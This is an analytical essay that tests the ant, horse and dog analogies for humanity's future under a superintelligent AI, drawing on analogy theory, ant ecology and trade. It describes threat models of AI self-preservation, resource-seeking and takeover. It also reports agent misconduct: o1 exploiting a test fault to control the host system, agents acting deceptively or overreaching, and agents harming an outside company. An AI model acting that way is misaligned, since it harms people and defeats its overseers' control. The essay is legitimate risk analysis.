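# Ants, horses and dogs: three animal comparisons for humanity's future with advanced AI

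## The three comparisons and how to test them

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence often compare humanity's relationship to AI with the relationship of an animal to the humans it lives beside. Ants, horses and dogs are common choices, and they imply very different futures.

A builder who clears a plot for a house destroys the ant nests in the soil. The builder has nothing against the ants and may not know they are there. In the AI version, a powerful system covers the land with power stations or whatever else its aims require, killing the people who live there. Indifference means giving another creature's interests little or no weight, without wishing it harm. The cost of sparing is what the stronger party gives up by leaving the weaker one and its living space alone. An indifferent builder with nothing to gain from the plot would leave the nest intact.

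Horses pulled ploughs and carts until engines did the same work for less. Upkeep is the cost of keeping a worker alive and able to work, which covers feed, stabling and care for a horse, and subsistence for a person. Once a horse's work is worth less than its upkeep, an owner who keeps horses only for work has no reason to go on paying. In the AI version of this scenario, redundancy, machines do people's work for less than a person's upkeep, and people lose their economic use and whatever depended on it.

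Dogs did better. People feed them, house them and decide which of them will have puppies. In the AI version, a system keeps people in much the same way because it likes them or finds them useful, so humanity survives but depends on it. This involves domestication, which is inherited change in a population whose keepers shape its breeding (taming changes only the individual animal). It also involves domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will. A well-fed dog with a kind owner is dominated even if the owner never uses that power.

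These ideas are much older than computers. Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler meant the horse as a well-treated servant, though, not as a worker replaced by engines. H. G. Wells gave the ant comparison to an artilleryman in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). In the chapter *The Man on Putney Hill*, the soldier says that humans and the invading Martians were never at war, any more than men and ants are. Ants build their cities until men want them out of the way. But people are "eatable ants", so he expects the Martians to cage, fatten and breed them, and probably to make pets of a few.

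### What the comparisons assume

All three comparisons concern a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a system trained on human writing would level off at human ability. Such a system learns from almost everything people have written, while an apprentice learns from a few teachers. It can also write its own software tools and run them on many machines. Computers can already search through far more possibilities than any person can, as the Go program AlphaGo showed. People pool their abilities too, but only through speech and writing, which are slow.

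Why would the aims of such a system differ from ours? Developers do not write an AI's aims into it line by line. They train it until its behaviour scores well, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records 14 chains from 12 speakers that run from mismatched aims to catastrophe. The steps go roughly like this:

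1. A very capable AI pursues aims that do not match human welfare.
2. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any aim, so the AI does both.
3. Most possible aims have no place for humans.
4. The AI therefore competes with humanity and displaces it.

The second step does not require anything like a fear of death. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that the "self" in self-preservation could be a set of goals that a copy would share with the original. The third step looks weaker. Developers do not pick an AI's aims at random from all possible aims, so the share of possible aims that leave room for people is weak evidence of which aims an AI would have.

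A second argument in *Why They Disagree*, found in six chains from four speakers, is about power: a far more intelligent party can predict and exploit a less intelligent one, so people could neither control nor negotiate with an AI far more intelligent than they are. The counts show only how often speakers in the study argued this way, not whether they were right.

The animal comparisons start from the conclusions of these arguments. They assume that the AI has aims of its own and that it has the upper hand, meaning that it gets its way when its aims and ours conflict. Many people dispute one or both assumptions. The ant comparison can't settle that dispute, because the builder already has the upper hand over the ants when the story starts.

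### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case to draw a conclusion about an unfamiliar one, though the conclusion never follows with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives the basic form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it.

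One of the entry's examples is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. The planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and some have moons, so Reid found it "not unreasonable" to think that they have inhabitants. Later philosophers disagreed about how good the argument was. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The same disagreement comes up with AI, where the claim that people could end up like ants needs far less support than the claim that they will.

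Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, sorted the features in such a comparison into three kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy is the features the two share, such as mass. The negative analogy is the features they don't share, such as colour. The neutral analogy is the features that nobody has yet been able to place in either group. These terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. As knowledge grows, the neutral features should move into one of the other groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

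A comparison between people and ants has a very large neutral part, since nobody has yet observed a superintelligence with the upper hand. Listing more likenesses does not necessarily make the comparison stronger. Bartha illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

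Hesse therefore required a causal link, within the source, between the shared features and the feature inferred about the target. She also rejected any analogy in which the target turned out to lack an essential feature of the source. For example, scientists had modelled heat as a fluid, but on her view the model became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Bartha thinks both rules are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin reasoned well when he predicted that metal points would attract lightning, even though he had only a long list of similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity, with no known cause connecting them. What counts as essential also depends on the argument's conclusion. Bartha replaces Hesse's rules with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities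 and the further feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

He illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the suggestion, one lists what the proof about rectangles relies on and checks whether any of it is missing in three dimensions, rather than counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

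### A two-step test

For an animal, the place of the proof is taken by the causes of its fate. Bartha's two conditions then become two questions to ask about any feature of the animal's case:

1. Would the animal's fate have changed without this feature?
2. Does the feature hold between AI and people?

A feature that gets a yes to question 1 is a deciding feature. A comparison holds only if AI and people share it.

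Wells's artilleryman applies something like question 1 when he corrects himself. He adds one feature, that Martians can eat people, and his forecast changes from Martians clearing people away to Martians farming them. Whether the stronger party wants anything from the weaker one is a serious candidate for a deciding feature.

If two features would each have been enough to doom the animal, removing only one doesn't change its fate, so the test has to remove both together. The test also has to specify whose fate it is about, because the nest under the house is gone, but ants as a whole do well around people.

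For the ants' small size, the answer to question 1 is no, because a builder who wanted the ground and gave rabbits no weight would destroy a rabbit warren on the same plot too. Question 2 therefore does not arise. If anything, being small helps a species survive. The artilleryman in *The Man on Putney Hill* remarks that "if we were the size of ants we might pull through", since human society is too bulky to hide. A similarity can count against a conclusion in serious science too. McKay argued in 1993 that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Both places are cold, but this similarity weakens the argument because cold is bad for life.

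Dropping size also fits what psychologists mean by analogy. Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines it as one system of relations that holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. People would therefore have to stand in the ants' relation to a stronger party, but not resemble ants. "Small" might still be shorthand for "easy to overlook", a different feature that needs its own test, which is whether a builder who had noticed the nest would have acted differently.

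Ants' inability to talk to us is a much harder case. A colony that understood a warning could move before the digging started, or might agree to stay out of the kitchen in return for sugar left in the garden. So speech could well have changed the nest's fate. But the colony would also need something we wanted and a way to keep its side of a bargain, and it is not obvious that speech would help much without those.

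People and AI systems already exchange messages in ordinary language, which makes question 2 look easier but does not settle it. The ants' silence may stand for a wider gap than the lack of a shared language. A superintelligence could understand every word people say and still find human speech too slow, or human promises too unreliable, for a deal to be worthwhile. Or it might find that talking to people is useful and takes little effort.

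### The objection that another animal would do as well

Some critics would dismiss such comparisons without testing them. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that they establish almost nothing about real AI systems, although people often intend them as arguments and others mistake them for arguments. He also thinks that people choose them selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, had compared developing an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming at first but can tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows how an AI that seems friendly could turn out to be dangerous, but denies that it shows this is likely.

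Matthijs Maas makes a milder version of the same point in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of 55 analogies for AI published by the Institute for Law & AI. He writes that several analogies are always available for a new technology, and each supports a different story about how to regulate it. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in war, with very different legal results. An analogy can also miss an important trait or suggest one that does not exist. The review's entry on animals compares them to AI, not to humanity. *Analysis of key AI analogies* adds that relying on any single comparison leads to blind spots and overconfidence.

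The objection is right about a comparison made without supporting reasons. If someone says only that people will be to AI as ants are to people, a listener can answer "or as dogs are" with just as little support.

*Analogy bank for AI safety*, a forum post that collects such comparisons, gives an example about cigarettes. One person argues that governments regulate cigarettes because they may do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI as well. An opponent replies that cigarettes are addictive and AI is not. The first person answers that addiction was only one kind of harm, and that what matters is exposing people to risks they cannot meaningfully consent to. The comparison has helped them find a premise about AI that can be judged without mentioning cigarettes.

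Similarly, Maas does not ask people to give up analogies but lists questions to ask about each one, including which features it highlights and which it hides. Barnett asks for detailed arguments about AI itself, and a comparison should become such an argument after the two-step test. The ant comparison becomes a claim about a party that gives human interests no weight, wants the ground people live on, and would lose something by going around them. A reader can dispute each part of that claim. Barnett's golden retriever comparison also becomes useful, because anyone who prefers it to the chimpanzee has to explain what made dogs safe to live with and whether AI developers can reproduce it.

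Barnett's own prediction needs the same scrutiny. He expects AI systems to enter society gradually, trained on human data and selected by people for roles that people want filled. He is extending the trends of 2024 to systems that match human intelligence and begin to exceed it slightly, and he may be right about those systems. Applying his prediction to a superintelligence with the upper hand requires the further assumption that habits from the gradual period will last after AI gains that advantage.

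One part of his criticism holds fully. He accepts examples as evidence of how likely something is only if someone first gathers all the relevant cases, not just the striking ones. Nobody chose ants, horses and dogs that way, so we can't estimate our own odds of a bad ending by counting the bad endings among the three.

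## Ants: harm without malice

The best-known versions of the ant comparison come from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. All three used it to argue that an AI could destroy people without hating them.

Hawking's version dates from October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher asked what to tell students who pictured the danger as it appears in the *Terminator* films. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project might flood an anthill without hating ants. In another answer he said the conflict would come from the AI's need for resources, some of them ours, and credited the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The World Economic Forum's *These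 were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows that he used the anthill passage again in his last book.

Harris (2016) described more considerate builders in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that people sometimes take trouble not to hurt ants, even stepping over them on the pavement, and destroy them only when they get in the way of a goal, such as putting up a building. In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Musk said that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity if it were in the way "without even thinking about it", as road builders destroy an anthill. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes the passage.

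Each of these passages describes what happens if an AI's goals conflict with ours. Harris also called the outcome likely, because he assumed that intelligence is information processing, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. Those assumptions are reasons to expect a superintelligence, but the ant comparison also depends on its goals, which they don't address.

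### The argument in four premises

Without the ants, the argument goes like this:

1. The stronger party has large projects.
2. Those projects use land, matter or energy that the weaker party lives on.
3. The stronger party gives the weaker party's interests little or no weight.
4. The weaker party cannot prevent the projects.

If all four premises are true, the weaker party dies wherever the projects reach. Malice is not on the list because it fails question 1 of the two-step test. A dam builder who hated ants would flood the same anthill as one who did not. The anthill could survive if there were no dam, if the dam were in another valley, if the builder cared about ants, or if the ants could stop the work, so all four premises pass the test and are deciding features.

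The comparison assumes the last premise, that one party has the upper hand. The weaker party could also avoid harm by trading, if it had something the stronger one wanted. The other three premises are open to question.

### Whether an AI would have large projects

A superintelligence that wanted nothing beyond a solar panel and some quiet would leave us alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that at least some superintelligences would want far more than modest resources. His argument is partly about commercial incentives. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies say they want AI to cure cancer and do new engineering, and he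 doubts that a system that gives up easily could do either.

Yudkowsky gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The model was supposed to break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model searched the network and found a second fault, which gave it control over the system running the test. It then started a new copy of the software with a command that printed the answer it was looking for. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that reached correct answers, and Yudkowsky thinks this also taught it to persist. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without any emotion. A version that eased off once it was winning would be harder to build.

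But Stockfish relentlessly pursues only chess and has no use for anything outside it, such as a river valley. Persisting at a task is different from seeking ever more resources or power, and the evidence so far is mostly about persistence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

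Yudkowsky gives two arguments for moving from one to the other. The first is that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort. An AI that came out of training with a hundred jumbled goals would therefore probably have at least one that it could always serve slightly better by using more energy. The second is that an AI built to minimize its own effort might create a successor without that limit, since doing so could be the easiest way to achieve its goals. He offers no experiment for either argument, and it is hard to see what experiment on current systems would settle them. The premise is easier to satisfy because it requires only one ambitious AI. More modest AIs wouldn't help us unless they were willing and able to stop it.

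### What human projects leave for ants

People have been indifferent to ants for as long as they have been building, and ants are still abundant. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there are 20 quadrillion ants, with a total mass of about 12 megatons of dry carbon. That is more than all wild birds and mammals combined, and a fifth of the mass of humanity. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022), a commentary on the research, gives the figure as about 2.5 million ants per person.

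The number comes from counts of ants in leaf litter, scaled up to each type of habitat. Fayle and Klimes think researchers probably sampled mostly undisturbed land, which could make the total too high. But they also expect better counts from soil and treetops to raise the total, and on balance they call the estimate conservative.

People have modified 55% of the world's ice-free land. Ants survive there because fields and gardens still have soil, warmth and food, not because they avoid us. Our use of the land still harms them, as forests generally have more ants than plantations do. But a farmer and a road builder can be equally indifferent to ants and affect them very differently.

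Two quantities determine how many survive. Let *f* be the share of the habitat that the stronger party takes, and let *u* be the fraction of the original population that the taken land can still support. If the population was spread evenly at the start, the share that survives is

1 − *f* × (1 − *u*)

Suppose that people have taken 55% of ant habitat and, purely for illustration, that the taken land supports half as many ants as before. Then 72.5% of the ants remain, and half would remain even if people took all the habitat. If the taken land supports no ants, like the ground under a reservoir, the ant population falls in proportion to the remaining habitat and reaches zero when people take everything. So far, people have put reservoirs and car parks on a small part of the land and farms on a large part, which suits ants fairly well.

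We could live beside an indifferent AI, as ants live beside us, if its projects were small or left the land around them usable. The danger comes when *f* approaches 1 and *u* approaches 0 together. An AI that covered the continents with machinery, or captured the sunlight before it reached the ground, would leave the people it overlooked nowhere to live.

People would probably be in trouble well before that point. One ant nest can lose its ground with little effect on a nest a kilometre away, but a city depends on distant farms, mines and power stations. The ants' survival is also evidence only about human projects at their present size. It gives no reason to think a stronger party's projects would stop growing before they used up the habitat.

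### When builders move the nest

Builders do sometimes save the ants. Two years after Musk's remark about the road, his company Tesla was preparing to build a car factory on 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) cites German newspaper reports that workers would dig out many ant colonies with shovels and small diggers and move them off the site. Tesla also had to move reptiles and five bats, and promised to hang 400 nesting boxes for birds, according to DW's *Tesla can cut down German forest for 'gigafactory'*.

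The German railway company Deutsche Bahn does this too. Its *Protection even for the smallest* describes how workers moved two nests of the black-backed wood ant, which is highly endangered in Germany, at Karower Kreuz station in Berlin. They carried the anthills away in large paper bags, then put a ring of sugar around them to feed the ants while they settled in.

These ants were no stronger or cleverer than the ones under an ordinary road. Their nests were moved because somebody thought the ants mattered. A little concern was enough, because moving a nest is cheap. The builders still took the land. A court allowed the clearing at Grünheide to go ahead, and the factory stayed where it was.

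Outsiders can also press a builder to take the ants into account. DW reports that Tesla announced its measures after an outcry from environmental groups, some of which had taken the company to court. The ants could not prevent the project, but their defenders could at least make it more troublesome. People facing a superintelligence with the upper hand would need a defender of comparable power, probably another AI. Moving nests also requires free land, so it gets harder as the builder's projects take up more of it.

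### A rule for when the stronger party spares the weaker

These cases fit a simple rule. The stronger party spares the weaker one if

*w* × *L* > *c*

Here *L* is what the weaker party stands to lose. The weight *w* is how much of its own resources the stronger party would give up to prevent one unit of that loss, and *c* is how much it would have to give up to spare the weaker party.

Suppose a builder would pay a tenth of a cent to save one ant, and a nest holds 500,000 ants. The builder would then pay up to €500 to save the nest. If a crew can move it for €300, the builder has it moved. If saving it requires building the factory elsewhere, at a cost of €50 million, the builder destroys the nest. To change that decision, the builder would have to care about ants 100,000 times as much. So the same person can be kind to ants on the pavement and ruthless to them on a building site, as in Harris's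 talk, without caring about them any less.

A law can protect ants from a builder who cares nothing for them, as long as someone can enforce it. A fine for destroying the nest adds to the left side of the inequality, and the builder will move the nest once the fine is larger than the cost of the move.

The rule also depends on the stronger party noticing the weaker one. Someone who loves ants could still bulldoze a nest they hadn't seen. A superintelligence would hardly overlook eight billion people and their cities, so the risk of being overlooked matters less for AI.

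If *w* is exactly zero, the left side is zero no matter how much the weaker party stands to lose, so even the smallest sacrifice needed to spare it is too much.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's 2024 post is about that last case. He was answering advocates of faster AI development who argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. His example is a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that collects all its light. An AI would have to leave a hole in the shell to spare Earth.

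The hole would be small, because Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area π*r*², where its radius *r* is 6.4 million metres. At Earth's distance *d*, 150 billion metres, the light is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore *r*² ÷ 4*d*². The same share of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77.

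Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but Yudkowsky predicts that he won't. His willingness to give matters much more than his wealth. In a bigger solar system, sparing us would take a smaller share of the total resources, but that wouldn't make an AI care. An AI would also be unlikely to spare us by chance. If Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion, and the number of possible things is far larger.

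Commenters objected to the choice of Arnault because he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare something for people in need would have been right. One defender of the post answered that he gives for purposes of his own, and not to you in particular. Another commenter pointed out that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. Most people would find that more reasonable than asking for a gift, because they give some weight to what belongs to others. An AI that gave it no weight would see the same loss in letting humanity keep something as in giving it a gift.

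The $77 figure also probably understates what an AI would give up by leaving Earth as it is, because it assumes the AI has already enclosed the Sun. Early in its growth, an AI would have only what it could reach from Earth, so leaving the planet alone might mean giving up most of its resources, or at least accepting a long delay. The AI might also have a use for the planet's matter, and people left to themselves could build a rival AI.

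### Whether slight care would be enough

The more serious reply is that even if Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, an AI may place some value on humans rather than none. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already made this argument in comments on essays by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the post didn't address it.

Christiano points out that human beings care a little about creatures too weak to demand anything from them. We kill cows when it gets us something we want, but we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting whatever weak creatures existed. Humans, our only example of minds this intelligent, have this trait. Human preferences are also messy and numerous, and a mind with more separate preferences is more likely to have a kind one. AI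 systems learn to imitate people, and their training rewards them for treating people well. Christiano does not find this very comforting. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he objects to treating death as nearly certain.

An AI that cared as much as Christiano thinks people do could easily leave us our sunlight, because a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what reaches Earth. He also asks why anyone should be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to us. But a trillionth of the Sun's output is only about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives, so an AI that cared that little and had a Dyson shell around the Sun would not leave a gap for Earth's sunlight.

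An AI might still keep people alive in some other way. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts. A trillionth of the Sun's output would cover that nearly 500 times over, although growing food would use up much of the surplus. An AI that cared about us very slightly could therefore treat us as Deutsche Bahn treats wood ants, by taking the land and moving the nest. One commenter doubted even this, because an AI that had started taking Earth apart would have to use a lot of resources to provide air, food and a safe place to live, and it might not care about us enough to do so.

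Yudkowsky and Soares have since given a different answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, because they also want other things that conflict with preserving it. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change us.

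Suppose that, among many other preferences, an AI wanted "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or decide that every animal counts as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as examples of the many forms slight care could take, not as predictions. They expect an AI not to care at all, and *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same supplement, says the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes Earth for its resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

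The examples are a good answer to anyone who expects slight care to produce a pleasant future, but they support the ant comparison less well. In several of them people go on living under conditions they would not have chosen, which is closer to the life of a kept animal than to the fate of ants in a flooded anthill. If Christiano is right that the weight could be slightly above zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how easily such slight care could go wrong, the ant comparison is a poor guide to what would happen.

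We can't tell from the behaviour of current systems whether the weight would be zero. In July 2026, AI agents under test harmed an outside company while pursuing a test objective, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Malice isn't needed to explain the harm, and to that extent it resembles the road and the anthill. But the harm alone doesn't show whether the agents gave the company no weight or some weight that the goal outweighed. At the prices in Yudkowsky's example, the dispute is over whether an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for us, and no test of an agent's ordinary behaviour comes close to measuring a preference that small.

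## Ants: whether a stronger party would trade with a weaker one

Trade could protect people even from an AI that gave their interests no weight. Such an AI would have no reason to spare them under the sparing rule, but a stronger party may also leave a weaker one alone because it gains more by trading with it than by clearing it away. People who suggest that advanced AI might trade with us are often told, "We don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, begins an essay with this exchange.

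Grace takes the reply literally and asks why we don't. She thinks most people who say it assume that ants have nothing we want, and that we could simply take it if they did. Her own explanation goes like this:

1. Ants could do work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of a pipe, carrying glue to a crack or checking foundations for rot. They could also leave our kitchens.
2. People can't take most of this by force. Force gets us dead ants, some soil and the crumbs they were carrying.
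3. People could afford what ants would need as payment.
4. The trade fails because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it. They may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment they made five minutes ago.
5. AI systems can communicate with us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not stand between AI and people.

In terms of the two-step test, Grace argues that the lack of communication is a deciding feature and that AI and people don't share it.

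### Hiring a million ants

Grace supports the third step with some arithmetic. She found on a website that an ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a million ants need 2 kg of food a day, and 2 kg of sugar costs around $3. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, to feed the rest of the colony, so they might want more than enough to feed themselves. She guesses $5 a day for the million ants.

To estimate what $5 would buy, she starts with meat ants, which take "weeks" to strip a carcass. If that means three weeks for a 1.5 kg carcass, the colony moves about 70 g a day. She estimates that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 g of crumbs a day, about the weight of a bread roll. So the ants could keep the floor clean for about $5, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

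Grace looked up the ants' food, the weight of the roll and the cleaner's rate. The $5 wage, the three weeks, the size of the carcass and the amount of crumbs are guesses. At $35 an hour, $5 buys less than nine minutes of a cleaner's time, so the ants are cheaper only if the cleaner would need longer than that to do the floor.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. A million ants that ate 2 kg a day would finish a 1.5 kg carcass in less than a day. At 2 mg per ant a day, 70 g feeds only 35,000 ants, so the meat ants either had other food or numbered far fewer than a million. If 35,000 ants can clear the cafeteria floor, their sugar would cost about ten cents a day, which would strengthen Grace's case. Sweeping is also one of the jobs where she thinks ants have the least advantage over people.

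Several commenters doubted that ants lack only the ability to communicate. A cleaner, for example, also has to judge when the floor is clean and find the bin when somebody has moved it. If ants fail because they can't understand the job, people might similarly fail when a superintelligence wants something they can't grasp. Grace answers that a deal can be useful even if the weaker party doesn't share all of the stronger party's concepts. With ants, "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be useful. That seems right for simple jobs. A drug company can hire an outside laboratory to make a set of compounds without telling it which disease they are for.

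### What a trade needs

Communication is one of four conditions for a trade:

1. **A surplus.** The work is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller to do it.
2. **A shared signal.** Each side can show the other what it wants or offers.
3. **Some assurance.** Each side has enough reason to expect the other to deliver.
4. **No better alternative.** The stronger party does better by trading than by taking what it wants or getting the work done some other way.

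Suppose a clean floor is worth $20 a day to the cafeteria's owner, and the ants won't work for less than $3. At a wage of $5, the owner gains $15 a day. If a robot can do the same job for $2 a day, the owner would gain $18 with it. Even if the ants accept $3, the owner gains only $17, so the owner chooses the robot. Or suppose there is no robot, but a developer will pay $40 a day for the ground under the nest. The owner gives up the clean floor and takes the $40. In both cases the ants lose the job even though they can still talk, keep their word and do work worth more than their wage.

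Grace's essay is mostly about the second condition, with some doubts about the third. The objections to her are mostly about the fourth.

### Honeyguides and honey hunters

People have something close to trade with a few wild animals. Greater honeyguides are African birds that eat beeswax but can get very little of it on their own. People can open bees' nests with axes and calm the bees with smoke, but may not know where the nests are. A honeyguide leads a person to a nest, the person takes the honey, and the bird eats wax left behind. Van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022), in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, count this as true cooperation, a term they reserve for coordination with wild animals that nobody has coerced or domesticated.

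The surplus from cooperation is easy to see. Honeyguides call to attract people, and people use special calls to attract the birds, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016). For *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues compared one such call in Mozambique with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. The call raised the chance of being guided from about 33% to 66%, and the overall chance of being guided to a nest from 17% to 54%. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first suggests that a guided search succeeded about half the time without the call and about four-fifths of the time with it, so the call seems to improve the guiding as well as make it more likely.

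Assurance is much weaker, because the bird works first and cannot make the hunter reward it. *When wax wanes* reports that Yao hunters in northern Mozambique traditionally leave the bird a small pile of wax, but *To Bees or Not to Bees* notes that people sometimes fail to reward the bird and birds sometimes stop guiding before they reach a nest. In interviews for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 30 of the 77 hunters who had followed a honeyguide to bees said that one had also led them to another animal, most often a snake or an antelope. *Guides and cheats* describes other honeyguides that have guided no one but scavenge wax after the hunter has gone.

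The partnership survives all this, presumably because an average trip is still worthwhile. Neither side has to make or remember a promise. A hunter who wants a guide next week has a reason to leave some wax today. This supports Grace's argument, because a trading partner can do without some of the mental abilities she suspects ants lack.

Honeyguides fall short on the fourth condition. Van der Wal and colleagues report that people may stop following the birds when beekeeping or another source of sugar becomes more attractive. The Yao hunters live where there is little beekeeping and little cash to buy sugar. In many other parts of Africa, the birds still try to guide people who have forgotten how to follow them or have lost interest. Honeyguides also eat insects, and as a species they are not threatened. A creature can survive the loss of a trade if it keeps its habitat and can feed itself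 without its partner.

At Twofold Bay in Australia, orcas drove whales towards human hunters, who killed the whales and shared the catch with the orcas. European settlers later killed two of these orcas, and many of the others left. The orcas' arrangement with the hunters did not protect them from other people. Similarly, a deal with one AI might not protect us from another.

### Ants that work without a bargain

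People have also used ants for about 1,700 years without any agreement. In Asia, growers put a nest of weaver ants in one tree and run bamboo poles to the neighbouring trees, so that the ants can hunt insect pests throughout the orchard. *1-Octanol emitted by Oecophylla smaragdina weaver ants repels and deters oviposition* traces records of the practice back to a book on plants that Ji Han wrote in 304. In the Thai and Vietnamese citrus orchards discussed in *Ecosystem Services from Edible Insects in Agricultural Systems*, ants gave the same yields as chemicals. Chemicals often do better elsewhere, but ants are so much cheaper that growers' profits rose by up to 47%.

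Grace is right that ants' work is worth money, but people get the money. *The oral repellent* mentions that people in China sold ant nests for pest control. The ants get trees full of prey, which may suit them very well, but people didn't have to find out what the ants would accept in exchange. Wells's "eatable ants" are also real, since people in Thailand and Laos eat the larvae and pupae.

Growers tolerate ants only where the ants' habits suit them. Some species protect sap-feeding insects on citrus trees from predators. *Biological Control of a Phytosanitary Pest (Thaumatotibia leucotreta)* stresses the need to keep these ants out of the trees, although they usefully eat other pests on the orchard floor. *New Tools for Conservation Biological Control* reports an experiment in a pear orchard that used artificial nectaries to attract ants to defend the trees. This comes closest to trade,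 but the ants don't have to understand that they are part of an exchange.

This makes Grace's second step look less convincing. We can't force an ant to mend a pipe, but we can arrange things so that its normal behaviour is useful to us. A superintelligence that understood people well might get work out of them in a similar way, without offering anything they would recognise as a deal.

Communication could even help a stronger party deceive or coerce a weaker one. One commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that we do communicate with ants in a way, mostly to deceive them with poison that tastes like food. Someone who understands language can also understand a threat. Enslaved people could talk, keep promises and do valuable work, but their owners took that work by force. A defence of *why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that nobody has to compensate people who can be forced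 to produce what others want.

Grace concludes that we may not easily become useless to AI systems, even if they take all power from us. She doesn't claim that communication guarantees fair treatment. If humans worked for AI systems under threat, they would be alive and useful in her sense, but they would not be trading with those systems.

### When the work has a cheaper source

Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. Still, she argues that AI could become very powerful well before it can do every human job, and that people might keep some niche uses for a while.

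That period could be important, because people might use it to bargain for something that lasts, offering their help now in return for a small share of the world's resources later. But a honey hunter rewards a guide the same day and will want another soon. An AI would have to keep its side of the bargain after it had stopped needing people's help, and they would need some reason to believe that it would.

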